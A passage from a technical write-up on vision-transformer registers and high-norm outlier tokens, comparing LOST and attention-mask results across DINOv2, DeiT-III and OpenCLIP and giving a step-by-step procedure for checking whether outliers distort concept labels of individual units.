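| Study | Model | Registers | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2 | Trained | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| Darcet and colleagues | DeiT-III | Trained | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
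| Darcet and colleagues | OpenCLIP | Trained | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2 | Test-time | 32.2 → 53.8 | 36.8 → 57.9 | 25.4 → 41.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | Test-time | 30.8 → 30.9 | 35.9 → 35.9 | 23.4 → 23.6 |

DINOv2 gains about 20 points on both VOC sets, whether the registers are trained or added later. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a DINOv2 trained with registers scored 56.2 on VOC 2007, only slightly more than the edited model. The edited model has the same weights as the original, so the high-norm patches must have caused most of the poor performance.

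Registers don't improve LOST's results on OpenCLIP, although OpenCLIP also has high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the model's attention values, where they had seen no outliers, so registers apparently had little to remove. Similarly, in labelling, a unit read after a suitable projection might be free of outliers that are obvious in the residual stream.

LOST resembles activation-threshold labelling in that both depend on patch-level maps in which a few extreme patches can replace the object, but it doesn't test labelling. LOST compares whole vectors, so a spike in one dimension can change a patch's similarity to every other patch. With a per-unit quantile, that spike would affect only its own unit, apart from the effects of normalisation. LOST also doesn't name concepts or set thresholds on individual units, so a gain of 20 points doesn't show how many labels would change.

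Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is closer in form to concept labelling. They turned the class token's attention map into a mask and compared it with the annotated object in 4,276 images. Test-time registers raised the mean IoU from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP but only from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2, and DINOv2 with trained registers scored 33.9. OpenCLIP gained the most here but nothing on LOST, so the benefit of registers depends heavily on which numbers the analyst uses.

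### A checking procedure

An analyst can check a particular set of labels without waiting for a general study:

1. Run the unchanged model on inputs of the length the study will use. Record the units' values and the length of each token's residual-stream vector at several layers.
2. Flag the first token, special tokens and any separate group of unusually long tokens. Fix this list before looking at the labels.
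3. For each unit, compute a top-quantile threshold from the unflagged tokens alone. Count the flagged tokens that exceed it and divide by the total number of positions to estimate the outlier share ρ.
4. Compare ρ with the quantile share α. Outliers can fill the whole mask if ρ reaches α, and a unit with a typical IoU of 0.05 can lose its label once ρ is about a fifth of α.
5. Label every unit again without the flagged tokens, and once more without an equal number of random ordinary tokens as a control.
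6. Report the units whose labels change, with both labels and both scores, and the number that change in the control.

In texts of 256 tokens with one spike each, for example, the lamp unit has no label in the original run but is labelled a lamp detector once the first tokens are removed. The report should include new labels like this one as well as labels that disappear or change.

When labels are logical formulas, the usual search keeps only a few candidates at each step and can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10% to 40% of the formulas it returned were not optimal when concepts overlapped. A small change in the mask could therefore lead the search to a different formula even if the best formula stayed the same. Their exact search prevents this, and they describe its running time as comparable to the usual method's.
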